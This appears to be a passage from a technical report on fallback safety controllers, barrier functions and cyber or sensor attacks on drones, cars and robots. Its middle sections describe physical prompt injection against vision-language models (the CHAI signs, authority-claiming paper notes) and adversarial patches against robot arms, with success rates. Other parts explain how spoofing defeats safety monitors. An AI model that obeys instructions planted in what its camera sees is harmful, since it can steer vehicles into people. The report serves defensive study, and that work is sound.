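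This example assumes that the drone reaches its commanded speed instantly. For a vehicle that takes time to slow down, h also has to include the stopping distance. Finding a valid h for a complicated vehicle with limited motors and brakes is an open problem, according to Jäger and colleagues.

Hobbs and colleagues present filters as a solution to the rapid switching that Simplex can cause, but Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly and wear out the motors. Both can be right, because a filter that responds smoothly to the true state may still respond jerkily to a noisy estimate of it. Blending the two controllers' commands also avoids abrupt switching, but Jäger and colleagues point out that the commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right,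 the average goes straight into it.

A vehicle that a safety filter keeps safe can also get stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses the unwanted resting points and endless cycles that these filters can create. For example, if a planner keeps sending a drone straight towards a building, the filter may remove all its forward speed and leave it hovering there until the battery runs low.

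### The latest moment for fallback

All of these methods have to act while recovery is still possible. Take a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that can brake at 3 m/s². It stops in 15 ÷ 3 = 5 seconds at an average of 7.5 m/s, so it needs 37.5 metres. It also covers 15 metres for each second that passes before the brakes take hold, which includes the time to detect the fault and switch controllers. For speed v, braking a and delay τ, the total distance is:

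D = vτ + v²/(2a)

If an obstacle is d metres ahead and the vehicle holds its speed, the latest moment at which detection can begin is:

t = (d − vτ − v²/(2a)) / v

With an obstacle 90 metres ahead and a delay of one second, this gives (90 − 15 − 37.5) ÷ 15 = 2.5 seconds. If the fault appears any later, the vehicle will hit the obstacle even if the fallback controller works perfectly.

| Delay | Distance needed to stop | Latest start of detection, obstacle 90 m ahead | Impact speed, obstacle 37.5 m ahead |
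|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 m | 3.5 s | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 45 m | 3.0 s | 6.7 m/s |
| 1 s | 52.5 m | 2.5 s | 9.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 67.5 m | 1.5 s | 13.4 m/s |

As the last column shows, a vehicle that brakes one second too late hits the obstacle at almost two-thirds of its initial speed, because braking removes most of the speed in the last few metres.

The barrier function is h = d − vτ − v²/(2a), and fallback works as long as h is not negative. With no delay, this condition has the same form as the safe set that Hobbs and colleagues derive for a car approaching a wall.

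The calculation assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay, but a hijacked controller might accelerate the vehicle. At 2 m/s² for one second, it would cover 16 metres, reach 17 m/s and need another 48 metres to stop, for a total of 64 metres instead of 52.5. The monitor also needs a margin for the time between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the safe set by an amount based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a time step. At 15 m/s and ten checks a second, that is 1.5 metres.

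These distances rule out some detectors. Averaging residuals for a minute can expose a gradual spoofing drift, but the vehicle travels 900 metres in that time, so the method is too slow to trigger emergency braking.

Switching too early is also a problem. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an activation less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not be a nuisance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Partly for this reason, the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

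### Slowing down and finding a safe state

Emergency braking is often unnecessary because graceful degradation would be enough, and the stopping formula gives one way to decide how much performance to give up. Suppose a car loses its lidar and its remaining sensors can see only 30 metres ahead. With the same brakes and a one-second delay, it can still stop within that distance if v + v²/6 ≤ 30, which allows a speed of up to 10.7 m/s. It can therefore continue at about 39 km/h, and the only loss is a later arrival.

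Some cars may come to rely on roadside sensors or data from other vehicles, but Bagchi and colleagues argue that each car still needs dependable perception of its own in case the wireless link fails. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design with a separate monitor and fallback for each of stability, guidance, route and mission, so a fault in a drone's delivery schedule does not have to cause an emergency landing.

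If the vehicle cannot keep operating even with reduced function, it should move to a minimal risk condition. The closest equivalent in control theory is what Hobbs and colleagues call a backup set, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safely. Cars and vertical-take-off aircraft can come to rest in a safe place, fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise recovery target for a car. The road is 200 metres long and 20 metres wide, with a one-metre shoulder along one edge. The car reaches the target when it is stopped anywhere on the shoulder, so stopping in the middle of the road does not count.

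How much this matters depends on the surroundings. On a quiet street, a car that stops in its lane mostly causes a delay. On a motorway, a following car at 30 m/s with the same brakes and a one-second reaction time needs 180 metres to stop, so a damaged car may be safer if it continues slowly to the shoulder or the next exit. On an ambulance route, a stationary car can endanger a patient in the ambulance behind it even if its own passengers are safe, and the danger grows if a whole fleet stops in traffic. A safe set that describes only the car's own position and speed does not account for that patient. Hobbs and colleagues use "innocuity" for the requirement that a recovery should not harm the larger system. Auto GCAS, for instance, does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling.

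A drone cannot just stop in mid-air, because a fixed-wing aircraft needs speed to stay up and hovering drains the battery. Hovering gives the software more time, but the drone still has to land, preferably away from people. Cardenas points out that preset landing areas fail if nobody has loaded them or if the chosen area is unsafe at the time. He proposes an AI model that uses camera images to suggest several landing zones, with reasons for each, while a Simplex-style controller handles lower-level control.

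A drone that uses a learned model to choose its landing site would adapt much better to a crowded city than one that uses a fixed list. But the fallback would then depend on learned perception, which is one of the things a simple fallback avoids. A reasonable compromise is to use surveyed landing sites where possible, check them with the camera, and let the model choose a new site only when the drone cannot reach any of them.

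Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. For example, a drone may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, so the drone may cross the boundary while it climbs. A combined controller could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes more time and money to develop.

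### Recovery after an attack

Reaching a safe state limits the harm, but the system may still contain false data or malicious software. Lu and colleagues define recovery as bringing the physical state back to a target condition after an attack. Their survey covers only 30 papers published between 2014 and 2023, and they note that researchers have studied detection far more than recovery. They separate methods that use a dedicated recovery controller, such as Simplex, from methods that keep the same controller and correct its inputs.

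One way to correct the inputs is to restore a trusted state from logged data. The software regularly saves its state estimate, and after an attack on a sensor it returns to a saved estimate from before the attack. It then uses the plant equation and the logged commands to calculate where the vehicle should be now. If the saved estimate is l time steps old:

x̂ₖ = Aˡx̂ₖ₋ₗ + Aˡ⁻¹Buₖ₋ₗ + … + Buₖ₋₁

This calculation needs no new sensor readings, so the attacker cannot corrupt it through the sensors, but its errors grow over time. If wind adds an acceleration of 0.05 m/s² that the model leaves out, the position is wrong by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The method in *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) therefore stops after a maximum tolerable duration. The saved estimate must also be older than the attack. If a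 spoofer has been shifting a drone's position for five minutes before anyone notices, every estimate saved in that time may be false.

Sometimes the software cannot determine the true state. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows how to list every state consistent with the readings when up to q sensors are corrupted. The list has one entry when the voting condition of Fawzi and colleagues holds. Otherwise it may have several, but it is still finite as long as the remaining sensors determine the state after any q are removed. The controller then looks for a command that is safe in every state on the list. For the drone whose two altimeters read 60 metres and zero, stopping the propellers is safe only if it is on the ground, while a slow powered descent is reasonable in both cases.

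Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to noisy sensors and applied it to drones in *Secure Safety Filter*. They acknowledge that some attacks leave no command that is safe in every state the drone could be in. For example, if the drone could be beyond either of two opposite boundaries, it would need to fly east in one case and west in the other. Their drone then switches to a zero-velocity command, which is cautious but not guaranteed to be safe.

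Malicious software requires a different remedy. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, restart the computer and reload its software from memory that nobody can modify during operation. Their method relies on inertia, since even an attacker with full control needs time to push a machine into a dangerous state. After each restart, the computer cuts its outside connections, runs the fallback controller and calculates when the next restart has to happen. It must satisfy three conditions, on the assumption that an attacker controls the machine until the next reboot is complete:

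- The machine stays within its safety limits until the reboot ends.
- It stays within them while the fallback controller then brings it under control.
- Within a set time, it reaches a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

The braking example shows how short this window can be. Suppose the car has 150 metres of clear road, an attacker can accelerate it at 2 m/s² but cannot steer, and a reboot takes one second. After T seconds of attack, the car has covered 15T + T² metres and needs another (15 + 2T)²/6 to stop. The total reaches 150 metres when T is about 3.6 seconds, so the one-second restart has to begin within 2.6 seconds. Restarting that often would make a car nearly useless. Abdi and colleagues expect restarts to have a negligible effect on slow systems such as temperature control, and a larger one on unstable systems such as aircraft. If the machine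 is too close to danger for any restart time to be safe, the fallback controller keeps control until the machine is farther from danger.

A restart removes the intruder but leaves the weakness that let it in. The route to safety can also expose the vehicle to attack again. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) requires a recovery path that avoids every state in which the attacker could interfere again. For example, a drone that loses its satellite signal to a jammer should not fly home past the same jammer, even if that is the shortest route.

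Bagchi and colleagues recommend "just good enough" recovery, which makes these problems easier. A drone that lands in an empty field has recovered well enough, even though it hasn't delivered the customer's parcel. Staff then have until the next flight, rather than seconds, to examine the logs, replace stolen passwords and correct altered maps.

### When the guarantees fail

A fallback controller can be correct and still act on false information. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard Simplex design, in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. If a spoofer shifts the position a vehicle gets from satellite navigation, the monitor may calculate that the vehicle is well inside the safe set when it is about to leave it. A second controller would not have helped the MK30 drones at Pendleton if it had relied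 on the same false altitude. Engineers can add a margin for sensor error, but if the car's position may be wrong by 30 metres, it must start responding 82.5 metres from an obstacle instead of 52.5. Giving the fallback an independent sensor is usually better.

An attacker may also attack the monitor. *S3A* (2012) addresses this by putting the monitor and the fallback controller on a separate chip, which also watches the main computer for unusual behaviour. Abdi and colleagues use an isolated hardware timer that can be set only once after each restart, so malicious software cannot postpone the next restart. Their guarantee assumes trustworthy sensor readings, and they state that it does not hold under sensor jamming.

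It is less clear what a monitor should do when its own inputs look wrong. Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. That is sensible for an aircraft with a pilot, but on an unmanned vehicle it could let an attacker disable the protection by faking a failure. A slow car on a quiet street can reasonably stop whenever its monitor's inputs look suspect, but an aircraft near the ground has no equally safe default.

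An attacker may trigger the fallback deliberately to stop deliveries or block a street, as people have done by placing traffic cones on driverless cars. Ames and colleagues distinguish safety, which means that bad things do not happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually do. The Simplex proof covers only safety, so it offers no protection against such attacks. A less sensitive trigger would make them harder, but the vehicle would travel another 15 metres during each extra second of checking. If a person has to reset the vehicle, a moment of jamming can cause a long stoppage, but if the vehicle resumes as soon as the signal returns, an attacker can switch the fallback on and off repeatedly. Slowing down first, and resuming only when independent sensors agree, would reduce both problems.

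Finally, physical damage can make the model wrong. If worn brakes slow the car at 2 m/s² instead of 3, it needs 56 metres to stop. A monitor that still allows 37.5 metres will let it hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s, even with no delay. *SoK* describes a similar problem in software, where an overrunning task silently delays a controller that engineers proved stable at one sampling rate. Designers could always assume the weaker brakes, but with the one-second delay, the car would then have to allow 71 metres for every stop instead of 52.5. Jäger and colleagues propose separate safe sets for different conditions, which would waste less space if the car can measure the condition of its brakes before it needs them.

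## Experiments and field records of cyber-attack and sensor deception

The guarantees in the last two sections assume that an attacker can reach only some parts of a system, such as a minority of its sensors. Researchers have tested such limits on real and simulated machines for more than a decade and have often got past them. Their success rates measure how often an attack works once someone attempts it. There is much less evidence on how often people attempt attacks outside a laboratory.

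### Earlier attacks on sensors

In 2012, Todd Humphreys's team from the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite-navigation signals to a small helicopter drone in New Mexico. The signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its controller flew it towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. In 2015, researchers in South Korea showed that sound can make a drone's gyroscopes, which measure rotation, give false readings. Seven of the 15 types of gyroscope they tested were vulnerable, and one drone crashed in all 20 trials, though the speaker was attached to it. In 2019, a team led by Yulong Cao used false laser returns to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an obstacle that wasn't there. The attack succeeded about 75% of the time.

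Lidar attacks have since become more dangerous because newer ones hide real obstacles, rather than creating false ones that make a car brake unnecessarily. In 2025, Takami Sato and colleagues reported hiding obstacles from a car moving at 60 km/h. A 2026 review of attacks on car perception, also titled *SoK*, cites work on hiding obstacles from lidar and on disturbing cameras with sound. Satellite spoofing has become routine in war zones, as a later section describes.

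Much of the recent work targets cameras. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews this work for cars. It cites studies of attacks that use natural-looking shadows, printed patches that deceive more than one kind of camera, and poisoned training data, which lets the attacker plant a weakness before the car is on the road.

An attack can succeed without causing a crash. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's car drives ahead of a vision-based car and gradually diverts it from its route while appearing to drive normally. The attacker has to keep influencing the other car through many rounds of perception, planning and control. A Simplex monitor might never intervene, because the diverted car need not come close to hitting anything.

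*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) used no defences in any of its tests, partly to keep the comparison between attacks clean and partly because heavy defences would need more computing power than its platforms had available. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but the results provide little evidence about vehicles that have defences.

### Printed signs as commands: CHAI

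Some drones and robots now use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Such a model can handle situations it wasn't specifically trained for, such as choosing a roof for an emergency landing in an unfamiliar city. But it also reads any text in view and may treat that text as an instruction. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the model is only supposed to examine.

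In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs to carry out prompt injection. The attacker only needs to place a sign in the camera's view and doesn't need access to the vehicle or its software. A program searches for wording that the target model tends to follow and colours that strengthen the effect. It tests each candidate on several images so that a single sign works from different positions.

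The team tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks with signs added digitally to the images. In the first, a drone had to choose which of two roofs to land on, and the sign was on the crowded one. The second used DriveLM, a research driving system in which the model answers a series of questions about six camera views before it picks an action. The sign was meant to make the car take an unsafe action, such as turning while pedestrians were crossing. The third used CloudTrack, which helps a drone find an object from a description. The drone was looking for a police car, and the sign labelled a civilian car as one.

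On the images used to design the signs, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 72.8% of landings, 81.8% of driving decisions and 92.0% of searches. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landings, which differs from the figure in the current version of the paper. It also gives 95.5% for the police-car search, which is in the paper's text but not in its results table.

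The table first gives results for signs tested on images that their designers never used, which is a harder test. It then gives the results of the team's tests with a physical robotic vehicle. "No sign" is how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer when no sign was present.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, new images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
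| Police-car search, new images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The sign accounts for nearly all of GPT-4o's wrong answers, but the headline rates greatly overstate its effect on InternVL. In the driving test, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition, which would mean that reading text well can make a model easier to attack.

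In the physical test, a second robotic vehicle stood directly in front of the first, so the right command was to stop. The team printed the signs and photographed the scene from the robot's viewpoint, varying the light and the positions of the sign and the obstacle. GPT-4o's explanations often show what went wrong. One mentions that moving forward could cause a collision, then cites the sign as a reason to think that doing so is safe.

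Most of these results concern single images, but a drone in flight sees a roof many times. The team therefore also ran the landing task as a closed loop in AirSim, a flight simulator, where each decision changes what the camera sees next. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, it landed there in 92% of runs, despite seeing the roof from changing heights and angles.

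The sign's wording matters more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time with badly chosen words, even in the best colours. It succeeded 25.5% of the time with well-chosen words in plain black and white, and 72.8% with the full method. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby may not understand a sign that affects the model. With simulated rain, it still succeeded in 72% of GPT-4o landings.

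An abstract pattern was much less effective. The one the team made for another model, LLaVA, changed the landing decision in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in only 40% when it covered 64%.

CHAI assumes that the attacker knows the instructions the vehicle's designers gave the model and can test signs on the model beforehand. Keeping those instructions secret may not be enough to prevent an attack. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, attacked ten models without knowing what the user had asked. Their attacks succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated cases, and in over 80% with a camera-equipped ground vehicle, despite motion blur and changes in distance and light.

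The bigger limitation is that few vehicles depend on these models the way the tested systems did. CHAI used just over a hundred images, and its driving target was a research system. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for most safety-critical control, so cars mainly use them in supporting roles. A car with a separate braking monitor could still stop for a pedestrian after its language model output an instruction to go.

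The landing drone is worse off, because its fallback includes choosing a landing site. If a model suggests the landing zones, as CHAI researcher Cardenas has proposed, a controller that keeps the drone level during descent would not help when the model picks a crowded roof. This strengthens the case for surveyed landing sites.

### Whether newer models resist

Some evidence suggests that newer models obey signs less often, but it does not show that they judge signs better. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with both misleading text and helpful text, such as a warning that an appliance is out of use. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 8% of the misleading instructions and 65% of the helpful ones. The newer GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones, although it could read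 the text well.

Ignoring signs is a poor way for a driverless car to resist forged ones, because the car would also ignore a genuine "road closed ahead" sign and could drive into a real hole. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed text in the scene more often than GPT-5 did, and they also carried out more of the misleading instructions.

The largest set of trials, reported in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), used photographs of a real robot workspace with paper notes on the table. The task was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The 5,670 trials combined 20 attack notes and one harmless note with three layouts and three versions of the task. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never produced the attacker's result.

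These averages hide large differences between notes. Ordinary labels never worked, while notes that claimed some kind of authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. Failures were more common when the task was clearer. Gemini's failure rate rose from 21.3% with the simplest command to 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives a false note something to overwrite. They attribute Qwen's low failure rate to its tendency to overlook text in the scene, so the rate might rise if an attacker made the note more conspicuous.

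A model's size alone does not protect it. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs from smart glasses. The largest Qwen model was among the most vulnerable, while Anthropic's Claude models and a small Llama model were more resistant. Gemini 3 Flash did a little better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in most conditions, but much worse on some tasks.

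Li and colleagues also found that the success rate fell with distance, from 67% at one metre to 29% at 2.5 metres against the largest Qwen model, and from 26% to zero against GPT-4o. This is a serious obstacle to attacking a car, because letters 3 centimetres high at one metre would have to be 90 centimetres high at 30 metres to look the same to the same camera. An attacker who controls a whole roof could paint letters that large on it, but they wouldn't fit on a sheet of paper held at the roadside.

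The weakness is widespread among older models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Newer models have since replaced the GPT, Gemini and Claude models in all these tests, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. The conflict that Chang and colleagues describe remains, because a useful robot has to obey some signs from strangers and ignore others.

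### Patches that disrupt robot arms

A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movements, so there may be no written plan to inspect. Attackers can disrupt such models with a patch, a printed image whose pattern is optimised to interfere with the network.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested five robot models in simulation with a 25-centimetre square patch that the attacker places under an object. They designed the patch using one model, FastWAM, then tried it on the others. Each result below covers 400 attempts at a task.

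| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, used to design the patch | 95.5% of tasks completed | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM, not used in the design | 99.0% of tasks completed | 92.3% | 36.8% |

The comparison with the random patch shows that more than half of FastWAM's loss in the first row came from having any unfamiliar picture under the object, which is a robustness problem even without an attacker. LaWAM coped well with the random patch but failed with the optimised one, so its result is better evidence of a real attack. It also means that an attacker may not need a copy of the target's model.

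Some patterns transfer poorly from one model to another. Chang and colleagues optimised faint noise against one small model and succeeded in over 94% of cases, but the same noise almost never worked on GPT-4o. Plain-language signs depend less on the choice of model, because any model that can read may follow them.

Other teams have made patches harder to notice or easier to produce. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, generated natural-looking patches that push the robot towards a chosen movement. When they could see only the movements of the target model, OpenVLA, their attacks succeeded on average 86.0% and 79.3% of the time in two sets of tests, about twice as often as an earlier method. But the measured success rate was already 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one, so part of it reflects errors the robot would have made anyway. They also report repeatable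 effects from printed patches on a real Franka robot arm.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used only the start of a robot's run to design a patch for the rest of it. They report significantly fewer completed tasks in simulation and on real robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) develops a single patch meant to work across different moments, viewpoints and scenes. Both studies suggest that an attacker does not need to know exactly what the camera will see.

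### Software flaws that spread between robots

Signs and patches affect only the machines whose sensors pick them up, but a software flaw is a common-cause failure because it can affect every machine that runs the same code. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on a US road with a journalist at the wheel. The manufacturer then recalled 1.4 million vehicles, to cover all the models that might share the weakness.

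In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth system that connects several Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, and gave an intruder complete control of the robot's software. The researchers called it "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them automatically. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

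A year later, Olivier Laflamme published another way to hack Unitree's G1 humanoid. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) reports that it gives an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of the $20,000 robot without a password. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* adds that one compromised G1 can attack others nearby, but that Laflamme tested this on only two robots in the same room.

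Two robots are enough to show that the attack can pass from one to another, but not how far it would spread. A robot alone in a house has no others in range to infect, but in a warehouse where dozens of identical robots pass one another all day, one infection could reach most of the fleet. Turning off wireless set-up after installation, where the maker allows it, would probably help more than buying spare units. In 2026, Anthropic also studied how AI could drive worms that spread among household devices.

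### Attacks outside the laboratory

Few confirmed attacks in the field resemble the experiments. In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities, drove them around and shouted abuse through their speakers, as ABC News in Australia later reported. The company blamed passwords stolen from other services. A stolen password gave the intruders the same controls as the owner, so they did not need to deceive a sensor or an AI model.

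An Indian case from July 2026 came closer to affecting vehicles on the road. In many cheap electric vehicles, owners can use a phone app to connect to the battery management system, which monitors the battery and controls its power. Autocar Professional's *Govt's EV App Block Puts Spotlight on Vehicle Cybersecurity* reports that the government asked Google and Apple to remove seven such apps, including BAT-BMS, after concerns that people were using them to interfere remotely with other people's vehicles. *Blocked EV BMS Apps Trace Back To China* (Singh, 2026) linked three of the four apps publicly identified by then to developers in China.

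The government's request is on record, but the July reports still called the misuse "alleged", so this incident is not a confirmed attack. The apps' origin does not show that their developers intended harm. If the allegation is right, an ordinary app was enough to misuse the batteries because they accepted commands from people who should not have had access.

The government responded with a rule about the vehicles as well as the apps. In September, it added security tests for battery systems with Bluetooth or other wireless connections, according to Singh (2026) in *EV BMS Cybersecurity Testing Now Mandatory in India*. Dey (2026) reports in *MoRTH Mandates Cybersecurity Testing for Wireless-Enabled EV BMS* that electric two- and three-wheelers must pass seven assessments. Testing the vehicles is a better remedy than removing apps, because people who already have an app can keep using it and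 others can write new ones.

Attacks on companies are easier to confirm, because the victim may have to report them. The Indian vehicle maker Bajaj Auto told the authorities about a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock up data and demand payment. According to Autocar Professional's *Bajaj Auto Reports Ransomware Attack, Says Operations Safeguarded After Swift Response*, the company did not disclose whether the attack had disrupted production or exposed data. Even a confirmed incident may therefore not show whether harm spread from a system's virtual parts to its physical ones.

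Security vendors publish much higher counts of vehicle incidents. They sell protection against these incidents, and their totals usually combine data leaks, keyless car theft, ransomware at suppliers and flaws that researchers found. These totals can help an insurer or a company's IT department, but they don't show how often an attacker has changed the way a vehicle moves, so they don't measure the same risk as CHAI's success rates.

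### Why so few cases are on record

No case in this record involves a stranger's sign or patch taking over a working vehicle or robot. One likely reason is that, until recently, very few machines in public places used a vision-language model to make decisions, and a forged command has no effect on a car whose software never treats text as an order. Such attacks will have more targets as more robots adopt these models.

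Poor logging could also hide attacks. A deceptive sign leaves no trace in the software, and the attacker can remove it afterwards. If the operator logs only the vehicle's position and speed, the attack looks like an ordinary model error.

When logs miss attacks, a record of no attacks is weaker evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose an operator completes 3 million trips and records no attacks. If the logs would show every attack, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one attack per million trips, by the same calculation as for failure-free flights. If they would show only one attack in ten, the limit rises to about one attack per 100,000 trips.

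Better logs of printed-sign attacks would be fairly easy to keep. In Samarakoon and colleagues' trials, the model's written explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, so an operator who saved the explanation and the matching camera image could search for such cases later. Patches are harder to trace because a model that outputs only movements gives no explanation, but a saved image would at least show that something odd was in view.

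Lack of motive probably explains more of the gap than poor logging does. A criminal who wants money can use ransomware, and someone who wants to stop a driverless car can use a traffic cone. Optimising a sign to deceive a vehicle takes more skill and brings no obvious profit. Where the motive is strong, attacks on machines are well documented. Stuxnet had a specific military or political target, and armies jam and spoof drones every day because it helps them survive. A low count of attacks in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that vehicles can resist them, and the count could rise quickly if someone found a way to make money from diverting deliveries or stopping a fleet.

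## Experiments that test protections

Most of the attacks in the last section met no defence. To test a protection, researchers have to run the same attack with and without it, preferably using attackers who have studied the protection. The best-documented trial of this kind is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a red team (people hired to test a system by attacking it) tried to break in before and after the rebuild.

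### Verified software in two aircraft

The HACMS aircraft were a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The red team initially had six weeks, the design documents and the source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The team compromised the helicopter within an hour. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) attributes this to configuration and memory problems involving other suppliers' components.

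The engineers responded with formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They installed seL4, a verified microkernel, on the computer that communicates with the ground station. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages. The seL4 proof shows that a program in one partition cannot affect another partition except through channels the designers have allowed. One partition held the critical code, including all communication with the ground, and the other held Linux and a camera program, neither of them verified. A separate computer kept the aircraft stable.

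The engineers also rewrote critical code in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors, for example by fixing the length of every array. According to DARPA (2025), they rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They then proved that the software has no memory errors, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives.

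| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Six weeks, documents and source code | Took over the quadcopter in flight; compromised the helicopter within an hour |
| After phase 1 | The same, against the quadcopter by radio only | No break-in |
| After phase 2 | The same, plus administrator rights in the Linux partition of both aircraft | Wrecked the camera program, but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight |
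| Final helicopter software | A tampered USB device and tampered camera software on board | Neither attack worked |

The phase 2 test is the most informative because the attackers started from inside the aircraft. They launched one attack while the quadcopter was flying. The camera program failed, but everything needed for flight kept working. DARPA later repeated the test on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard. The attackers also knew the defence well. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they had taken part in the design meetings.

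The protection had little effect on performance. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling, and passing a message through seL4 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. However, the first secured quadcopter lost some functions, and only about 80% of its satellite waypoint navigation worked.

The engineers were able to replace the helicopter's software gradually. In the first phase, they ran its existing Linux software on top of seL4, and in the next two phases they rewrote critical parts. Fisher and colleagues compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. For a company with years of old code, the most useful lesson from HACMS is probably to put that code in a partition first, because this limits the damage from an attack long before anyone has finished a proof.

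### What the proofs left out

The proofs cover only software and hold only under certain assumptions. HACMS treated the hardware as correct and excluded attacks that need physical access, because a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, so a thief with that user's credentials could do the same. They also accepted that anyone can jam a radio link, and required the aircraft to follow a preset plan when the link fails.

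The protections also don't prevent sensor deception. The engineers generated the quadcopter's state-estimation filters in Ivory, which protects them from memory errors, but the filters still process a spoofed satellite position as if it were real. The theoretical limits on detecting false readings therefore apply to verified software too.

The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which the engineers considered acceptable because the verified mission computer isolated it from the outside. They had also not verified most of the tool that assembled the final software.

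Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, was more qualified than the programme's headline results. It found an "unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, but also some remaining vulnerabilities. One aircraft could still cross its geofence, the boundary of its permitted area. The testers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software had a poor model of how well it could slow down. In both cases, the specification did not match what its designers wanted.

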